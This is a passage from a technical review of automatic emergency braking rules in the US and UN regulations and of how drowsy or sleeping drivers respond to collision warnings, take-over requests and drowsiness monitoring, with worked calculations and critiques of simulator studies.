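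The assumed one-second reaction time matters most above 80 km/h, where a robot presses the brake in every test. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h and the warning sounds 3 seconds before impact. A driver who brakes after 1.0 second has 56 metres left, and the car can stop if it slows at 6.9 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes after 2.13 seconds, the average for sleep-deprived drivers in Lowrie and Brownlow's simulator, has 24 metres left. Even slowing at 9 metres per second squared, the car would hit the vehicle at 66 km/h unless it had already begun to brake by itself. The standard requires AEB to operate at that speed but includes no test of how much it must slow the car without the driver, so a carmaker could pass with a system that relies on the driver pressing the brake.

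In the hardest test with a braking car ahead, human response time hardly helps. At 80 km/h, a gap of 12 metres is 0.54 seconds of travel. If the car in front slows at a₁ from a distance d, and the car behind brakes harder at a₂ after a delay t, the two just avoid touching when

t = √(2d(a₂ − a₁) / (a₁a₂))

With d = 12 metres, a₁ = 4.9 and a₂ = 9 metres per second squared, t is about 1.5 seconds. The real allowance is slightly longer because the car in front takes up to 1.5 seconds to reach its full deceleration. A driver who needs a second to react to the warning would have to hear it within about half a second of the car in front starting to brake, and then brake fully. The robot brakes at 0.4 g, less than the car in front, so without added braking the test car would hit that car. NHTSA accepts that even an attentive driver would struggle here.

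### The 0.8-second warning in the UN regulation

Many countries outside the US approve cars under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020). The regulation does not require carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB), but governments can. A draft European Commission act, for instance, ties the EU's vehicle safety law to a later version that also covers bicycles. The figures here come from the original text.

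Under that text, AEB for collisions between cars must be active at least between 10 and 60 km/h and must demand at least 5 m/s² of braking. The warning must use at least two of sound, light and vibration. If the car is going too fast for the system to avoid the crash by itself, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, provided the system can foresee the crash that early. If it can't foresee the crash in time, it must warn as soon as it detects the danger. For pedestrians, the warning may come as late as the start of braking.

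The regulation requires an early warning only where automatic braking will not be enough. In January 2026 regulators received a proposal to align the car-to-car warning rule with the rules for pedestrians and bicycles, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists the proposal as withdrawn.

The regulation also limits how fast a car may still be going when it hits a stationary one. These limits reveal roughly how late the car may start to brake. If it approaches at speed v, brakes at a rate a and hits at speed u, then braking must have begun at a time to collision of

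T = (v² − u²) / (2av)

The last column uses this formula with hard braking at 9 metres per second squared and leaves out the time the brakes take to build up force.

| Approach speed (km/h) | Highest permitted impact speed, loaded car (km/h) | Latest start of braking (seconds before impact) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 45 | 15 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 35 | 0.61 |

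A car that waits until about 0.6 seconds before impact and then brakes hard would roughly meet the limits at every speed. To stop from 80 km/h without help from the driver, as the US standard requires, the same car would have to start braking 1.2 seconds before impact.

Adding 0.8 seconds to 0.6 gives the latest warning such a car could legally sound, 1.4 seconds before impact, though carmakers may warn earlier. To stop from 60 km/h at 7 metres per second squared, the driver would have to start braking 1.2 seconds before the projected impact. That leaves 0.2 seconds after the warning, which is too short for anyone to react. The driver could still swerve or brake to soften the impact, but on the curve for surprised drivers only about one in five would have pressed the brake by the time the automatic braking began.

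Safety ratings push carmakers to exceed the UN minimum. NHTSA notes that Euro NCAP tests cars at speeds similar to its own and that many cars earn full marks for avoiding collisions. Buyers may therefore get better braking than the UN limits require, though meeting the rating criteria is voluntary.

### If the sleeping driver's foot stays on the accelerator

A driver who falls asleep at a steady speed may leave a foot on the accelerator. The two rules treat this case differently.

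The US tests assume a quick human response even in the runs where nobody brakes, because the test driver or robot fully releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning. In the driver model that Schumann and colleagues built, moving between the pedals took 0.2 seconds, so a person who brakes after 1.0 second would lift off the accelerator after about 0.8. The only exception is the run with cruise control engaged, where no foot is on the pedal. That run comes closest to a sleeping driver, but a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, doesn't have to give a warning in it.

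The UN tests do cover a driver who keeps a steady foot on the accelerator. From at least 4 seconds before impact, the test driver may not adjust any control, except to steer slightly to keep the car straight. A driver who was pressing the accelerator to hold a constant speed therefore keeps pressing it while the car brakes.

A driver whose foot stays still on the accelerator adds little force against emergency braking, because at a steady speed the engine only balances air and rolling resistance, which are small by comparison. The greater danger is that the software treats the pressed pedal as an instruction to cancel. The UN regulation requires carmakers to give drivers a way to interrupt both the warning and the braking. This can be any "positive action" that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency, such as operating the direction indicator or pressing the accelerator hard to the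 floor (a kick-down). The carmaker gives the approval authority's testers a list of the actions it has chosen.

The regulation assumes that pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel shows awareness, but neither input can confirm it. A motionless foot does not count, but a sleeping driver who slumps may push the pedal down, giving the car the same signal as someone accelerating out of danger. A driver who wakes in alarm could also jerk the wheel.

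The US standard has no clause on overriding automatic braking with the accelerator. In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA ruled out the brake pedal as a way to cancel AEB but left carmakers free to provide another. The proposal also described a data recorder that would log why automatic braking had ended, with the driver's use of the throttle as one possible reason, so the agency evidently expected such overrides to exist. The final rule also lets carmakers weaken or release the braking when the driver makes an emergency steering movement, provided the car still passes the tests. Neither the proposal nor the final rule specifies how far a pedal must move before the car may treat the movement as deliberate.

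The UN regulation allows an off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB), but it must take at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h. The US standard forbids an off switch, with exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. Under both rules, AEB generally comes back on when the driver next starts the car. Neither rule makes the timing of braking depend on whether the driver is awake. Separate rules govern drowsiness detection.

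### Why emergency braking starts late

A forward collision warning works only if the driver responds within the time its designers assumed. Designers can set it to sound early, because an unnecessary beep does little harm by itself. Automatic emergency braking needs no response from the driver, but an unnecessary stop can startle the driver and cause a rear-end crash, so designers delay braking until few other ways to avoid a collision remain.

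Carmakers defended late intervention when they objected to the speeds in the US rule. Honda argued that AEB should intervene only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable, and as late as possible, so that it does not interfere with steering. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, cited NHTSA research in which steering and braking both need 0.61 seconds to avoid an obstacle at about 35 km/h. Above that speed, braking needs more time than steering.

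Simple mechanics explains the pattern. To stop in time, a car travelling at speed v with deceleration a must start braking v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle, so the time needed grows with speed. Moving sideways by a distance y with a sideways acceleration a takes about √(2y/a) seconds at any speed. If a is 8 metres per second squared in both cases, moving 1.5 metres aside takes 0.61 seconds, which is also how long before impact the car must start braking to stop from 35 km/h. At 80 km/h, it must start braking 1.39 seconds before impact, when an alert driver still has nearly 0.8 seconds in which to begin a swerve. The calculation underestimates the time needed for steering because it leaves out turning the wheel and straightening up again.

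The 0.6 seconds implied by the UN limits is close to the last moment when a driver can still swerve clear. Whether or not the drafters intended it, the limits suit a car that waits until the driver can no longer do so. If the driver is asleep, that wait can cause an avoidable crash. At 80 km/h, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in time if it starts 1.39 seconds before the projected impact, but hits at 60 km/h if it waits until 0.61 seconds.

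NHTSA rejected the steering argument. It doubted that a driver who had been inattentive until moments before a crash could swerve safely, since the next lane may be occupied or, on a two-lane road, have oncoming traffic. It cited an experiment in which an obstacle shot into the road from the side while the next lane was clear. When the obstacle appeared 1.5 seconds before impact, 43% of drivers only braked, 57% braked and steered, and nobody only steered. At 2.5 seconds, 72% only braked and 14% only steered.

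These results support braking early, but they don't fully answer the carmakers' concern, because more than half of the drivers with the least time tried to steer. A system that brakes without blocking the steering would help these drivers, and the standard permits it. The drivers in the experiment had noticed the obstacle. A driver who hasn't noticed it won't swerve, so there is no reason to delay braking.

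The harder objection to answer is that earlier braking could cause more false alarms. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian argued that a system that brakes earlier must predict further ahead in space and time, which makes its estimate of a collision less accurate. Ford reported from an internal study in Germany that harsh automatic braking led to more rear-end collisions when the speed difference exceeded 60 km/h. NHTSA could not evaluate this because Ford supplied no data. The agency inferred from the comments that carmakers limit false braking mainly by making their systems less sensitive at high speeds, where drowsy drivers need them most.

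The UN regulation requires carmakers to avoid automatic braking in situations where the driver would not recognise that a collision was coming, which in effect assumes an alert driver. This spares alert drivers from confusing stops, but it also means the car may have to wait until a danger would be obvious to someone awake, even if the driver is asleep.

The US standard tests for false braking at 80 km/h in two harmless situations: driving over a steel plate like those used at roadworks, and passing between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes. AEB may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either. NHTSA calls these tests a baseline and far from comprehensive. It also relies on carmakers' interest in avoiding complaints and on its power to treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

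### What is on the road, and how many crashes it prevents

Cars do not have to meet the US standard until 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have another year. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a proposal open for public comment for 60 days after publication, although the headline suggests the change is final. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change. The carmakers' association also asked a federal appeals court to review the standard in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

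The agency explained the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". It was more confident in 2024, partly because a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided every stationary and slower-moving vehicle at all the speeds the agency planned to test. But preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems still do not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that road safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary and found it odd, given that the same government department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars that rely on automatic braking.

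Nearly all new US cars already have AEB of some kind, under a voluntary commitment that 20 manufacturers made in 2016. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2026) that the manufacturers had fulfilled it for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The commitment requires much less than the standard. In tests against a stationary vehicle at 19 and 40 km/h, a car qualifies if AEB cuts its speed by 16 km/h in either test or by 8 km/h in both. A car could therefore qualify and still hit the stopped vehicle at 24 km/h in the 40 km/h test.

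Even so, AEB prevents many crashes. NHTSA cites a 2020 IIHS estimate that cars with AEB have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and a 2022 estimate of 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. The agency expects its standard to save at least 362 lives a year and to prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. For comparison, in 2019 rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the US, and crashes of all kinds killed 6,272 pedestrians.

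Forward collision warning alone is also associated with fewer crashes in the analyses of police reports that Song and Wolfe cite. But a warning helps only if the driver responds, so the gap between its benefit and AEB's should be largest when the driver is asleep.

The 50% estimate covers all front-to-rear crashes, whether or not the driver was drowsy. It could understate the benefit for drowsy drivers, because AEB helps most when the driver would not have reacted, and alert drivers avoid many crashes without it. It could also overstate the benefit, because drowsy driving is more common at night and on fast roads, where AEB performs worst. Many of the near-crashes in the track experiments may also have involved a car leaving its lane, which braking for an obstacle doesn't prevent. An estimate for drowsy drivers would need crash data that reliably record whether the driver was drowsy, which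 police reports seldom do.

### High speeds, darkness and crossing traffic

About 40% of fatal US rear-end crashes happen on roads with speed limits above 97 km/h, where a car at the speed limit is near or above the top of the tested range. NHTSA caps its test speeds partly because a car that fails the test hits the test device, which can injure staff and destroy equipment. Luminar, a sensor maker, told the agency that systems it had tested worked at up to 120 km/h, but the agency kept its caps.

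The consequences of exceeding the tested range follow from the stopping formula. Suppose a car starts braking just early enough, measured in time to collision, to stop from a speed v₀. If it arrives at a higher speed v and begins at the same time to collision, it hits the obstacle at

√(v(v − v₀))

A car designed to stop from 80 km/h but travelling at 108 km/h would hit a stationary vehicle at 55 km/h if it began braking the same number of seconds before the expected collision. That's a severe crash, but without braking the impact would carry almost four times the energy. Carmakers can make cars brake earlier at higher speeds, but the objections about false braking are strongest there.

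In the US, NHTSA runs all its lead-vehicle tests in daylight on a dry, straight road, although only about 51% of fatal rear-end crashes happen in daylight. The tests therefore don't cover the night, when a sleeping driver is most likely to need automatic braking.

For pedestrians, the standard includes tests in the dark, with lower and upper beams, because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in dark conditions. When NHTSA tested 2019 and 2020 models with a mannequin that crossed the road, at least one car avoided it on every run at 60 km/h in daylight or with upper beams. With lower beams, the highest speed at which any car did so was 40 km/h. When the mannequin walked along the road ahead, most cars did poorly with lower beams at all speeds above 16 km/h. One of the better cars slowed substantially in two runs at 65 km/h and hardly reacted in another, so a driver relying on such a system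 cannot predict how it will respond.

The tests with vehicles do not include crossing traffic. The US standard defines the vehicle ahead as one facing the same way in the same lane, and the original UN text covers rear-end collisions with a car in the same lane. In November 2026 tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, three of four cars failed to avoid a vehicle turning into their path.

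Such crashes leave very little time to brake. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared must start braking at least 0.93 seconds before it would otherwise hit an obstacle. If another vehicle turns into its lane later than that, the car can stop in time only if it started braking before the vehicle entered the lane. The system would have to predict that the other driver will not wait, and it would brake unnecessarily whenever that prediction was wrong.

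## Does a warning bring a drowsy driver back in time?

A warning usually brings a drowsy driver back in time, but warnings fail most often for the sleepiest drivers. In a Bosch simulator, 17 drivers had a lane-departure warning. Fourteen of them together left their lane after 6 of the 37 warnings that sounded while they were sleepy, and the other three after 92 of 249. Most experiments on drowsy drivers have tested warnings about drifting out of the lane, which a driver can correct with a small turn of the wheel. They therefore show whether an alarm can rouse a driver, but not how soon that driver would brake.

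### Lane-departure warnings after a long time awake

Researchers focus on lane departures partly because, as Gaspar, Brown and colleagues (2017) note in *Evaluating driver drowsiness countermeasures*, drowsy-driving crashes tend to involve a single vehicle running off the road, often with no braking beforehand.

Ford tested four lane departure warnings on drivers who had not slept for 23 hours. They drove for three hours in VIRTTEX, a simulator that moves to imitate the forces of driving. Sometimes they drifted out of the lane themselves, and sometimes the researchers forced the car out. The car then played a recording of a rumble strip, vibrated the steering wheel, flashed a row of red lights, or applied a force to the wheel that indicated the angle needed to return to the lane. According to *Lane departure warning systems help drowsy drivers avoid crashes* (2006), all four warnings cut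 reaction times almost in half, and the combination of the vibration and the steering force worked best.

The averages do not show whether the warnings shortened the very long delays, which matter most to brake designers. The steering force also guides the driver's hands towards the right response, whereas a collision warning only alerts the driver, who must still move a foot to the brake.

Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *In-vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting*, tested warnings over a much longer drive at the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa. Their 72 participants, men aged 21 to 30 who had been awake since 8 a.m. or earlier, drove on a quiet simulated motorway from 2 a.m. for up to four hours. One group had no warning. Another had a lane-departure warning, which made a sound and showed an icon when the car was within 30 centimetres of a lane line. The third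 had the same warning plus a drowsiness alert, which made a sound, showed a coffee cup and suggested a break when the car's software classified the driver as sleepy.

| Group (24 drivers each) | Lane departures per minute | Mean time to regain the lane (s) | Median time to regain the lane (s) | PERCLOS in the minute before a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.27 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 14% |
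| Lane-departure warning | 0.12 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 19% |
| Lane-departure warning and drowsiness alert | 0.10 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 8% |

Drivers without a warning left their lane about once every four minutes. Those with a lane warning, either alone or combined with a drowsiness alert, did so about once every nine or ten. The researchers conclude that only the combined system reduced departures, because its p-value was 0.049 and the lane warning's was 0.061. But the departure rates with the two systems were almost the same, so the experiment gives little reason to think that adding the drowsiness alert prevented many more departures.

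The times in the table run from the moment a tyre crossed the line until the car was back near the centre of the lane and about to stay there for at least 1.5 seconds, so they include the steering back and are not reaction times. The warnings shortened them by about a third, which the researchers report as highly significant. But their test statistic is far larger than 24 drivers per group would normally produce with times this spread out, which suggests that the analysis treated every departure as a separate observation. Drivers who drifted dozens of times would then count dozens of times, and the result would be less certain than it looks.

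In the group with only the lane warning, drivers' eyes were nearly closed for 19% of the minute before a departure. The difference from the group without a warning was not statistically significant. The difference would make sense, though, if the warning prevented departures by drivers who were merely inattentive but not by those who were falling asleep.

Neither system led drivers to take more breaks. All three groups averaged between 1.1 and 1.4. To imitate the choice a tired driver faces, the researchers had promised a bonus for arriving early and threatened to withhold payment for running off the road. A warning can restore lane-keeping for a few minutes and still leave the driver just as sleepy for the next hour.

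In the earlier experiment by Gaspar, Brown and colleagues, people who had been awake for at least 15 hours did 45-minute drives in the same simulator. Software monitored their steering for signs of drowsiness and alerted 48 of the 72 drivers. Those 48 had fewer drowsy lane departures than the 24 drivers without alerts, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The drivers without alerts came from an earlier round of data collection, so the researchers had not assigned drivers to the two groups at random.

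Alerts that grew more urgent in three stages worked better than a single alert, mainly in the early morning when drivers were sleepiest. The single alert was the same as the middle stage, a two-tone chime or a double vibration, and the last stage was a repeating beep or vibration. The benefit may therefore have come from the stronger final signal rather than the gradual build-up. Drivers who had received alerts did not rate themselves as significantly less sleepy afterwards.

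### The drivers whom the alarm did not help

In *Effects of Lane Departure Warning on Drowsy Drivers' Performance and State*, Rimini-Doering, Altmueller and colleagues at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, recorded what drivers did after each warning. They used results from 53 young men who drove for about two and a half hours after a large lunch, mostly through simulated fog at 50 km/h. For 17 of them, the car made a directional rumble-strip noise when it predicted a lane departure. If the driver did not react appropriately within 400 milliseconds, the noise moved towards the centre of the road and ended with a bell.

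The researchers report that the warning could prevent almost 85% of lane departures caused by sleepiness. That figure comes from the 14 drivers who had few warnings. They left their lane after 16% of the warnings that sounded when they were sleepy, and never by more than 35 centimetres. Drivers without the system went up to 6.3 metres out of theirs.

The three remaining drivers received 249 of the 286 sleepy warnings and left their lane after 37% of them. Across all 17 drivers, 98 of the 286 warnings (34%) were followed by a lane departure. The true failure rate among drifting drivers may be higher, because some of those drivers would have corrected their course without a warning.

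Most of the three drivers' departures were small, but 14 exceeded a metre. The worst came in the last stretch of the foggy road, and some crossed the whole oncoming lane. The researchers suspect that the drivers had become used to the alarm, but growing sleepiness could explain the pattern equally well. The skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal, usually jumped when an alarm roused a driver, but in these three it sometimes stayed flat.

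None of the participants had lost a night's sleep, so the experiment may understate how often alarms fail for drivers who have. Some participants had far more of these failures than others, as with lapses in the laboratory.

### Does sound reach a driver whose eyes are closed?

Closed eyelids block a flashing light but not a sound, which is one reason to include a loud alarm in collision warnings. Whether the driver responds to the alarm depends on why their eyes are closed.

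Ong, Asplund and colleagues (2013), in *Now you hear me, now you don't*, had 19 healthy young adults respond to sounds, once when rested and once after about 24 hours awake. The researchers filmed the participants' eyes and rated how open they were at each sound, from 1 (fully closed) to 9 (fully open). They counted a response slower than 800 milliseconds, or no response, as a lapse.

After the night without sleep, lapses rose steeply as the eyelids closed, but in rested people the link was weak. Rested people can still be listening when their eyes are closed, whereas sleep-deprived people with closed eyes have often stopped responding to the outside world. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* draws the same conclusion and links slow eyelid closure to changes in brain activity that also accompany slow responses to sound.

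The sounds in that experiment were routine signals in a monotonous task. A collision alarm is louder and more urgent, so it should wake more people. Sleeping people can also respond to some sounds. In *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, researchers played words and made-up words to 48 napping people, 27 of whom had narcolepsy, a disorder that causes excessive sleepiness. Participants had to frown or smile three times depending on which they heard, and some did so while recordings showed they were asleep. But they knew the task in advance, and moving a few facial muscles is much easier than assessing a road and braking.

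The earlier calculation of crash risk assumed that nothing ends a lapse early. A driver in a lapse had 3.3 seconds to react to a hazard and a 42% chance of crashing. Suppose instead that an alarm sounds as soon as the hazard appears and ends the lapse at once in 66% of cases, the share of the sleepy warnings in the Bosch experiment that no departure followed. The risk is then

0.34 × 42% + 0.66 × 1% ≈ 15%

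This is a large improvement, but it assumes the alarm is equally good at ending short and long lapses. In the example, every crash during a lapse came from a 10-second one, because a driver in a 1-second lapse still had time to brake. The driver's eyes are also usually closed during long lapses. An alarm that ended all the short lapses and none of the long ones would leave the risk at 42%.

### Vibration and brake pulses

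A driver can feel a vibrating seat without looking at the dashboard, and loud music does not mask it. In an experiment on roadway departures, the Western Transportation Institute (2016), a US research centre, found that drivers reacted faster to seat vibration alone than to a sound or to both together. The combination was slower perhaps because two signals take longer to interpret. The sound caused larger steering movements, which could be dangerous if a startled driver overcorrects.

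The evidence is weaker for sleepy drivers. In the 45-minute drives, Gaspar and colleagues compared a sound with an icon, a vibrating seat, and all of these at once, and found no difference in drowsy lane departures. But with only 16 drivers for each kind of alert, they could have detected only a large difference. In Ford's simulator, steering-wheel vibration worked best with a corrective force, so that result gives little idea of how well vibration would work by itself. A vibrating wheel can also warn only a driver who is holding it, whereas a sleeping driver is still in contact with the seat.

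A brake pulse is a brief application of the brakes that the driver feels as a jerk. None of these experiments included one, so they cannot show whether it wakes people better than an alarm does. However, braking at 0.3 g for half a second slows the car by about 1.5 metres per second (5 km/h), whether or not the driver notices. That reduction is small, but an alarm does not slow the car at all if the driver sleeps through it. With a brake pulse, every false alarm also slows the car.

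### Supervising a car that drives itself

Many cars can now steer and control their speed on some roads. At level 2 of this automation, the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take back control when the car signals. Both levels rely on drivers at a time when they have little to do and tend to get drowsy.

For *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021), Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues had 59 people each complete two simulated drives of about 48 minutes in random order. Participants drove the car in one, and in the other they kept their hands on the wheel and watched while it drove itself. They had followed their usual sleep schedules, about six hours a night. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different people, and the last group listened to music of their choice.

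Participants made three to eight times as many slow rolling eye movements, which mark the transition from waking to sleep, while supervising as while driving. They also rated themselves more than a point sleepier on the nine-point Karolinska scale. After each drive they took a five-minute version of the button-press test, and 72% were slower after supervising than after driving, compared with the half or so expected if supervising made no difference.

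Reactions slowed slightly on average, by 16 and 22 milliseconds in the two groups without music, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. Lapses more than doubled in both groups, from 1.0 to 2.3 per test and from 0.6 to 1.7. With music, neither reaction times nor lapses differed significantly, though participants still felt sleepier and made more slow eye movements. The 72% is therefore the share of people who slowed on a button test after the drive, and it does not measure how late they would have braked during the drive.

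Flynn-Evans and colleagues also describe a simulator study by Saxby and co-workers that did measure braking. In a sudden emergency, drivers who only had to monitor the automation braked and steered later than drivers in full control, and more of them crashed into a van. This kind of automation can prevent many routine errors, but it makes drivers less able to handle the errors that remain.

### Why the average take-over time is a poor time budget

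When a level 3 car approaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a take-over request. The time budget is the time between this request and the car reaching that limit. The take-over time is how long the driver takes to start steering or braking after the request.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave participants a 60-second countdown. They also compared conditions within the same studies.

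| Comparison | Change in average take-over time (s) |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 |
| Vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Someone with closed eyes may be awake, so 1.19 seconds is not an estimate of a sleeping driver's delay. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their main analysis because many studies had not recorded it.

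The first row of the table shows one problem with using an average. Drivers take longer when they have more time, because they check the mirrors or settle into the seat. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, including one experiment in which average take-over time rose from 2.1 to 3.0 to 3.5 seconds as the time available increased from 3 to 7 to 11 seconds. The average therefore partly reflects what drivers chose to do when they had plenty of time, and may reflect a rushed response when they had little.

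The spread matters more for safety. In another experiment in that review, young drivers with no other task took over in heavy traffic after 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal curve, about 44% of these drivers would need longer than the average, and 1% would need more than 7.1 seconds. The 7-second budget that many experimenters use would give almost all these drivers time to begin responding, but the slowest would have no time left for the manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation rises with the mean (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make the times less predictable.

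The mean response times in these experiments also exclude the few participants who never responded. Suppose that 95 of 100 drivers take over after 3 seconds and 5 sleep through the request. The reported mean would be 3 seconds, but giving drivers a few more seconds would do little for the 5 who slept through it.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the recommended time budgets exceeded the average take-over time by about 6 seconds, which is more than twice the take-over time. They warn against very long budgets because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. Their approach suits drivers who are slow for a visible reason, such as reading or holding a phone, but predicting when a sleeping driver will wake up is much harder.

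### Taking over after sleep

Waking up does not restore normal performance immediately. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes sleep inertia as a period after waking when arousal is lowered, thinking is impaired, and the brain still shows more of the slow electrical activity typical of sleep. A driver in this state may judge a situation badly even with their eyes open and hands on the wheel.

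In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) used recordings of brain activity to confirm that drivers were in stable sleep before they had to take over. The drivers then made errors in the take-over and drove worse by hand. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking people in automated cars, summarises this line of work and reports that sleep added about 3 seconds to reaction times. Drivers given 15 seconds to take over drove significantly worse, while 60 seconds appeared to be enough.

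People take even longer when nothing forces them to hurry. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap in a simulator and measured how long they took to switch off the automation after an alarm. Over 33 drives, they took a minute and a half on average and about three and a half minutes at most. These times include stretching, adjusting the seat and any reluctance to get up, so they show how long people take at a comfortable pace, not how fast they could act in an emergency.

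At 108 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in the 3 seconds that sleep adds to a driver's reaction time. A collision warning usually comes only a few seconds before impact. Someone who wakes from a 2-second microsleep probably recovers faster than someone who has been in stable sleep, so the 3-second figure may be too high for most drowsy drivers. But if a driver is in stable sleep, a warning may wake them too late to prevent the crash.

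### When the driver never answers

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a form of level 3 automation for motorways and similar roads. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which regulators later raised to 130 km/h. The regulation requires the system to check that the driver is available and to issue a request, called a transition demand, when the driver must take over. The request must become more insistent if the driver doesn't respond.

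If the driver still does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre". This normally starts no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, though it may start at once after a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, generally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The regulation also allows a brake pulse, a brief period of harder braking that the driver can feel, as a warning. If a collision is imminent, the system has to respond without waiting for the driver.

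From 60 km/h, the car covers 167 metres during the 10 seconds and another 35 metres while braking. From 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres and then another 160 while braking. The car must be able to drive safely over that whole distance, so the regulation requires its sensors and software to handle the wait.

Ten seconds is enough for most alert drivers to begin a take-over, but too short for someone waking from stable sleep to drive well. The regulation doesn't depend on that person taking over, since the car stops if they don't. But a car that stops in a motorway lane is itself an obstacle, and a driver who wakes after 8 seconds may take the wheel while still confused.

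The same solution does not apply directly to emergency braking. A lane-keeping system can wait 10 seconds for the driver to respond because it keeps the car under control in the meantime, but a car closing on a stationary vehicle would use up the distance it needs to stop.

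## Can a car detect drowsiness and brake earlier because of it?

A car can estimate over several minutes whether its driver is drowsy, and a camera can detect closed eyes within a second or two. Neither method predicts when a drowsy driver will next fail to respond. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), cars earn safety-rating points if they warn or brake at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a drowsy or sleeping driver. EU law requires cars to warn drowsy drivers but doesn't require any change in braking.

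### Steering, eyelids and heartbeats

Carmakers first looked for drowsiness in the car's movements. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, the first system in a production car was Volvo's Driver Alert, which used a forward-facing camera to look for changes in lane position. Many later systems rely mainly on steering, often combined with the length of the journey and the time of day. An alert driver constantly makes small steering corrections, while a sleepy one makes fewer, lets the car drift, and then corrects with a large, quick movement. This method needs no camera pointed at the driver, but it registers a lapse only after the car has begun to drift. It also provides little useful information while the car steers itself or in towns, where drivers turn the wheel for many other reasons.

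A camera aimed at the driver's face films the eyelids directly, and software can use the images to time a single closure and to calculate PERCLOS over a minute or more. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a long fringe may hide the eyes. Euro NCAP allows a system to stop working when the driver wears lenses that pass less than 15% of the light the camera uses, provided the car tells the driver within ten seconds. Eyelid measurements also miss lapses that happen with the eyes open, which were the most common kind when Anderson and colleagues filmed people taking the button-press test.

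Heart signals take longer to read. The part of the nervous system that speeds and slows the heart changes its activity as a person gets sleepy, so researchers measure the intervals between beats. One common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive intervals. For intervals of 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −40, so RMSSD is about 45 milliseconds. Other measures look for slow rhythms in the intervals. The slowest of these repeats about every 25 seconds, so a heart monitor needs a recording of a minute or more to capture enough cycles and cannot show what happened in the last three seconds.

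The signs also depend on why the driver is sleepy. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (Wang, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) compares heart, skin and breathing recordings from four datasets. One came from 12 people who exercised until they were tired. The others came from drivers of partly automated cars who had sat through a monotonous trip, slept less than six hours the night before, or done mental tasks during a long drive. Breathing sped up with tiredness after exercise but slowed with drowsiness from monotony, and the skin's electrical conductance also moved in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that software trained on one kind of drowsiness may do badly on another.

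They name a higher heart rate among the signs that hold across all four datasets, but their result for short sleep looks like an exception. Their table gives a coefficient of 0.06 with a confidence interval from −0.11 to −0.01. The interval should contain the coefficient, so a minus sign is probably missing, and heart rate probably fell with drowsiness in that group. Each dataset also used its own method to decide who was drowsy, so differences that appear to come from the cause of drowsiness may come partly from the labels.

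### A drowsy driver is awake most of the time

A drowsiness estimate describes the driver's state over the last few minutes, but an emergency lasts only a few seconds. A car can use the estimate to judge that the risk is higher, but not to predict when the next lapse will come. In Skorucak and colleagues' simulator, microsleeps filled only about one-eighteenth of the typical drive, so even a perfect drowsiness detector would usually be flagging a driver who was awake at that moment.

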